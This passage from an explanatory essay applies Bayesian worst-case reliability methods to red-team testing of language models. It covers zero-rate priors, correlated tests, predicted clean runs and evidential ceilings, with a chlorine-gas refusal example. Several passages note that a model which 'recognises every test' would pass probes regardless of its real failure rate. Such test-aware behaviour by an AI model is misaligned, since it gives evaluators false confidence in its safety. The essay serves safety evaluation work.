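So no single prior is the worst for every purpose. The prior that gives the 40% mean puts 40% of its weight on a rate of 100%. A single clean probe eliminates all of that weight, so this seemingly cautious prior leaves the assessor certain that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The prior that gives the highest mean after 500 clean probes instead puts the 40% on a rate of about 1 in 400, which is high enough to matter but low enough to have a 29% chance of producing 500 clean probes.

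### Adding a belief that the rate is zero

Suppose the assessor also gives a 10% chance that the rate is exactly zero. The 60% then divides into 10% at zero and 50% between zero and 1 in 10,000. The worst prior puts that 50% at 1 in 10,000 and the remaining 40% just above that rate.

Let *C* be the chance of a clean run at a rate of 1 in 10,000, which is 0.9999^*n*. After *n* clean probes, the worst-case confidence is

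(0.1 + 0.5*C*) / (0.1 + 0.9*C*).

With 30,000 probes, *C* is 0.0498. The top of the fraction is 0.1249, the bottom is 0.1448, and the confidence is 86%.

| Clean probes | Worst-case confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 500 | 60.2% |
| 10,000 | 66% |
| 30,000 | 86% |
| 50,000 | 97% |

The 10% makes this difference because a model with a failure rate of zero passes every probe, while at any other rate a clean run becomes less likely with each added probe. But the gain is slow, and the 500 probes of the chlorine gas campaign add only a fifth of a percentage point.

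A developer could make progress look much faster by spreading the other 90% evenly over all rates from 0 to 1. After 500 clean probes, the assessor would then be 98% sure that the rate was zero. Strigini and Povyakalo warn about this choice because it puts nearly all of its weight on rates that a short test will rule out, even though it seems cautious because it starts with a high average failure rate.

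### Can a language model's failure rate be zero?

In conventional software, a zero failure rate means the program has no relevant faults. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest supporting that belief with evidence about how people built and checked it, for example by showing that the same team's earlier products ran for years without failing. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues limit such claims to software simple enough to be "possibly perfect".

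A language model usually chooses its words at random, and the standard formula for those choices gives every possible next word fragment a probability above zero. Unless the developer cuts off the unlikely fragments, every prompt has some chance of producing the chlorine gas recipe. That chance could be too small to matter, but the belief that the rate is exactly zero is false for most models as people use them.

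The more practical worry is that a few prompts might often cause failures. Kaur cites one prompt from the Claude 2 model card that disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses. For the overall rate to be near zero, there must be almost no such prompts. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.4 are not encouraging, since the two kinds of failure that never appeared on its adversarial prompts both appeared in real use.

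In their study of self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues set a floor of one fatal event in 10^15 miles rather than allow for a rate of zero, because a tyre can fail even if the software is perfect. They suggest that confidence in very low rates could come from a simple safety system that takes over from the machine-learning parts and that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. In the chlorine gas example, the nearest equivalent is a separate filter on the model's answers. But recognising usable instructions in any wording or language is hard, and developers usually give the task to another model.

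Strigini and Povyakalo propose "quasi-fault-freeness", a belief that the rate is very close to zero rather than exactly zero. If the assessor assigns 10% probability to the rate being at most one in a million, 30,000 clean probes still raise the worst-case confidence to 86%. If the 10% is instead on a rate of at most one in 100,000, the confidence reaches 83%. These beliefs are easier to defend than perfection, but someone still has to explain where the 10% comes from.

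### What doubt about independence does

All these calculations assume that the probes are independent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) asked what happens when the assessor isn't sure that they are.

They used a model from a 1973 paper by Jerome Klotz, in which each result can depend on the one before. It has two unknowns: the failure rate *p*, and λ, the chance that another failure follows a failure. If λ equals *p*, the tests are independent. If λ is higher, failures come in clusters, and so do passes. The chance that *n* tests all pass is

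(1 − *p*) × [1 − (1 − λ)*p*/(1 − *p*)]^(*n*−1).

For a failure rate of 1 in 500 and 500 tests, the chance of a clean run is 37% if the tests are independent, 61% if λ is 0.5, and 90% if λ is 0.9. If λ is 1, every test repeats the first result, so the chance is 99.8% however long the run is.

In Salako and Zhao's theorem, the assessor supplies a smooth prior for *p*, a probability that successive results are positively correlated, and a probability that they are negatively correlated. The theorem gives the lowest confidence that the system meets a target rate consistent with those inputs, provided that the two probabilities of correlation aren't too large. In the worst case, all the probability of positive correlation is assigned to rates that miss the target, with λ = 1, so a system that misses the target shows no failures during testing.

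They illustrated it with a target of 1 failure in 10,000 demands, taken from the assessment of a protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the UK. Three imaginary assessors had the priors Beta(2, 20000), Beta(1, 10000) and Beta(0.1, 1000). All three priors have a mean of about 1 in 10,000, but the chance of meeting the target is 60% under the first, 63% under the second and 83% under the third. Each assessor had a 5% doubt about independence in each direction.

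For all three, confidence rose with the first clean tests, reached a peak, and then fell towards zero. Working through the formula for Beta(1, 10000) gives these figures:

| Clean tests | Confidence if tests are certainly independent | Worst-case confidence with the 5% doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 500 | 65% | 64% |
| 20,000 | 95% | 83% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | 17% |

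Confidence falls because a very long clean run could mean either that the system has an extremely low failure rate or that the tests may be stuck on "pass". A smooth prior puts very little weight on extremely low rates, so the first explanation becomes less likely relative to the second as the run grows. Stuck tests would almost certainly produce a clean run of any length, so that explanation starts with a probability of 5% but eventually becomes more likely than all the alternatives combined.

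The decline therefore depends on the smooth prior as well as on the doubt. If the assessor also gave 10% probability to a rate of exactly zero, both explanations would remain consistent with any number of clean tests, and the confidence would level off at about 67% (0.10 out of 0.15). Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in the same direction, with the answers with and without independence much closer when the assessor has some belief in a zero rate.

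Doubt about negative correlation has no visible effect. Under negative correlation, a failure makes the next failure less likely, and at the limit of λ = 0, two failures in a row are impossible. But if failures happen once in 10,000 tests, two in a row are already so rare that ruling them out changes almost nothing. The chance that 10,000 tests all pass is 36.8% whether the tests are independent or λ = 0.

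Salako and Zhao suggest that tests could keep passing because they are too easy or because a faulty check misses failures. In red teaming, a judge that misses the recipe or a model that recognises every test would have the same effect. The Klotz model links each test only to the one before it, so it poorly describes attack families whose variants are tested in mixed order. The concern about shared causes doesn't depend on that assumption.

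In a sequel, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) allow for some failures during testing. They report that in some scenarios a run without failures gives less confidence than a run with a few, because a single isolated failure shows that the tests aren't stuck on one outcome. They also find that assuming independence is sometimes safe, and that an assessor who starts with too little confidence should not test, because failure-free results will eventually lower that confidence.

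A developer can act on this by planting recipes in the campaign as known failures. If the judge catches them, the 5% doubt about the judge shrinks, and further clean probes become stronger evidence. Planted recipes don't help with a model that recognises tests.

### Predicting future clean runs

The developer may care less about the rate than about the chance of getting through the next million requests without a failure. Salako and Muhammad (2025) solve this version of the problem in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. The assessor divides the possible rates into intervals and gives a probability for each. Each prior that agrees with those probabilities leads to its own Bayesian answer, and the worst of these answers is the conservative assessment.

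They show that, although the collection of priors is infinite, the statistician only has to consider those that put all of each interval's weight on a single rate. They also show that, when no test has failed, this weight lies at the upper end of intervals below one critical rate and at the lower end of intervals above it.

The assessor gives a 10% probability to a failure rate of zero, 50% to a rate between zero and 1 in 10,000, and 40% to a higher rate. After 30,000 clean probes, the worst prior puts all of the middle 50% at about 1 in 190,000. A model with that rate has an 86% chance of passing 30,000 probes but only about a 0.5% chance of passing a further million. The worst-case chance that the next million probes are all clean is therefore 19%, even though the confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 is 86%. After only 500 clean probes, the worst-case chance is 10%, the same as the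 original probability of a zero rate.

If the 10% covers all rates up to one in a million, not just zero, the 19% falls to 7%.

Salako and Muhammad also measured how many more tests are needed when a prior is only partly specified. With a uniform prior, 4,602 clean tests are enough for a 99% chance that the next 46 will be clean. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior assigns to failure rates below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The requirement rose to 46,861 tests. If one test fails, the requirement is 9,229 tests with the full prior and 52,320 with the partial one. As the intervals get narrower, the worst-case requirement approaches the ordinary Bayesian one, so the extra tests are needed because the prior's shape within each interval is unspecified.

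### Using the predicted clean run as the belief

These methods usually start from beliefs about the rate, but the expert in the running example predicted counts. Her prediction can serve directly as the constraint. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) includes the chance of passing *n* tests among the beliefs an assessor could state. The expert gave a clean run a 70% chance, so the average of (1 − *p*)^500 over the prior must be 0.7.

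If the statistician uses only that, then after a clean run of 500 independent probes, the chance that the next 500 are also clean could be as low as 70%. The prior that gives this answer is certainty that the rate is about 1 in 1,400, so the clean run does not change the estimate. Every other prior that fits gives a higher chance, including Beta(0.2, 100), which gives 89%.

For an upper limit on the rate, the worst prior puts some weight just above the limit and the rest at zero. If *C* is the chance of a clean run at the limit, the largest possible doubt after a clean run is

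(0.3/0.7) × *C*/(1 − *C*).

This is 5% when the limit is 0.45%, or about 1 in 220. The beta prior gave a limit of 0.17%, and the uniform prior gave 0.60%. Including the expert's average of one failure hardly changes the answer, because a tiny weight on very high failure rates can make up any shortfall in that average.

This limit meets all three standards. It uses something the expert said, it adds no curve, and anyone can compare her 70% with the results of past campaigns. It also shows how little the prediction supports. In the worst case, the confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 is zero, and the chance of a million uses without a failure is practically zero.

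The same method can be applied to the linking assumption. Littlewood and colleagues consider an old system with a known failure rate and an assessor who is fairly sure that its replacement is no worse. If the old rate is *p* and the assessor's confidence is *c*, the worst-case mean failure rate for the new system is 1 − (1 − *p*)*c*. Suppose a developer somehow knew that the probe failure rate was 1 in 3,000 and was 99% sure that the deployed failure rate was no higher. The worst-case mean would be about 1 in 97. Nearly all of it comes from the remaining 1% of doubt, because the developer has set no limit on how high the rate could then be and the worst case is that the system always fails.

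Zhao and colleagues applied this reasoning to a self-driving car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a fatal accident. If the company started out 90% sure that the car was 100 times safer than a human driver there, this record is enough for 95% confidence that the car is as safe as a human driver in that city. If the company is certain that a second city is no more dangerous, it needs no further testing. If it is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million miles without a fatal accident in the second city, and if it is 80% sure, about 170 million.

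### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

A method that always reports the worst-case answer may never justify releasing a system. Strigini and Povyakalo call pessimism a "two-edged sword" because it prevents dangerous mistakes but can make a prediction useless.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues had this problem when they tried to show that a program was perfect. Their imaginary assessor was 50% sure that the failure rate was zero and 99% sure that it was below 1 in 1,000. After 100,000 clean tests, the worst-case belief in perfection was 50.5%. No number of additional clean tests would raise it further, because an almost perfect program could pass them too.

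They responded by asking which priors a reasonable person would reject before seeing any results. They ruled out priors that put a lump of probability on any single rate above zero, since hardly anyone has reason to believe a rate is exactly 0.1234. To illustrate, they then allowed only beta distributions for the non-zero rates, but the belief in perfection still barely changed. It rose to 96% only when they also required both beta parameters to be at least 1.

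That last restriction would exclude the expert's own prior, because its first parameter is 0.2. So a rule meant to exclude unreasonable beliefs can also exclude a prior that matches an expert's stated predictions. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues accept that a regulator might refuse to limit the choice to beta curves, and they don't claim that the beta family is right.

A more serious objection is that the answer depends on which beliefs the statistician includes. With the 60% belief alone, 30,000 clean probes don't raise confidence at all, but with an additional 10% belief that the failure rate is zero, they raise it to 86%. A developer who wanted a particular answer could keep adding beliefs until they got it.

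Salako and Muhammad reply that the method can only be as conservative as the assessor's beliefs and the observations allow. A very bad worst case means that the evidence hasn't excluded an unfavourable possibility. Littlewood and colleagues describe the choice of beliefs as a compromise, since each extra belief makes the result less pessimistic but gives the assessor one more thing to justify. The developer's choice is at least visible, so a regulator can reject "10% at zero" and recalculate. The regulator would find it much harder to notice that the shape of a beta curve near zero was having the same effect.

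The method can also require less evidence than the alternatives. To show with 95% confidence that a car is as safe as a human driver, a standard non-Bayesian calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatal accident. The company that is initially 90% sure that its car is 100 times safer needs only the 69 million. If it is only 10% sure, it needs 476 million.

Strigini and Povyakalo discuss the objection that a belief in a zero failure rate is fragile. One failure disproves it, and the worst-case failure rate then becomes very high. They consider this a strength, because engineers who see a supposedly faultless system fail withdraw it and look for the cause. Their argument suits a reactor protection system better than a chatbot, whose developer expects occasional failures and would want a method that still works after one.

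For chlorine gas, the worst case is most useful as a check on the fitted prior. After 500 probes without a failure, Beta(0.2, 100) gives a 23% chance of no failures in a million further trials, while the expert's prediction alone guarantees practically nothing. A developer should therefore either find evidence about very low rates or drop the claim. The two upper limits on the failure rate, 0.17% and 0.45%, are close enough for a rough decision about common failures.

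### Reporting only the shift in the odds

A developer could also let the decision-maker choose the prior, and report only how far the result should shift that person's beliefs. A given testing budget limits how far any single result can shift the odds between an unacceptable failure rate and an acceptable one. Kaur calls this limit the *evidential ceiling*, and rescoring or regrouping the results afterward cannot raise it.

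If the two rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, for example, 500 clean probes multiply anyone's odds on the higher rate by 0.78. A failure would raise those odds, and for rare failures it would shift them more than a clean run would. In a campaign of 520 probes where the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean run if the unacceptable rate is below about 1 in 750.

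Kaur then derives how large the shift has to be from the cost of each error. Let *L* be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. Releasing is the better choice when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1/*L*. The odds after testing are the prior odds, *O*, multiplied by the shift, so the shift must be no larger than

τ = 1 / (*L* × *O*).

Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as costly as a delay. The table shows how many independent clean probes would justify a release, again for rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000:

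| Regulator's prior probability of the higher rate | Shift needed (τ) | Clean probes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 4,813 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 9,204 |
| 90% | 0.0011 | 13,595 |

Someone who gives the higher rate a 10% probability and someone who gives it 90% need numbers of clean probes that differ by less than a factor of three, so a large enough campaign could satisfy both. A campaign of 500 would satisfy neither, because after 500 clean probes this regulator should approve the release only if they already gave the higher rate a probability of about 1.3% or less.

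This way of reporting is more open than publishing a posterior, because the developer no longer chooses the prior odds or how serious an error would be. But it still depends on the prior unless the choice is between two exact rates. A regulator is more likely to ask whether the rate is above or below 1 in 10,000. The shift then depends on how the prior probability is spread over the rates on each side, and in the worst case there is no shift, which is why the assessor's 60% never changed.

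Kaur suggests working out the same kind of ceiling for expert elicitation but hasn't done so. This would require knowing how often experts predict a clean run for models that turn out to be safe and for models that don't. If experts give a 70% chance of a clean run equally often for both, that prediction shouldn't change anyone's odds.
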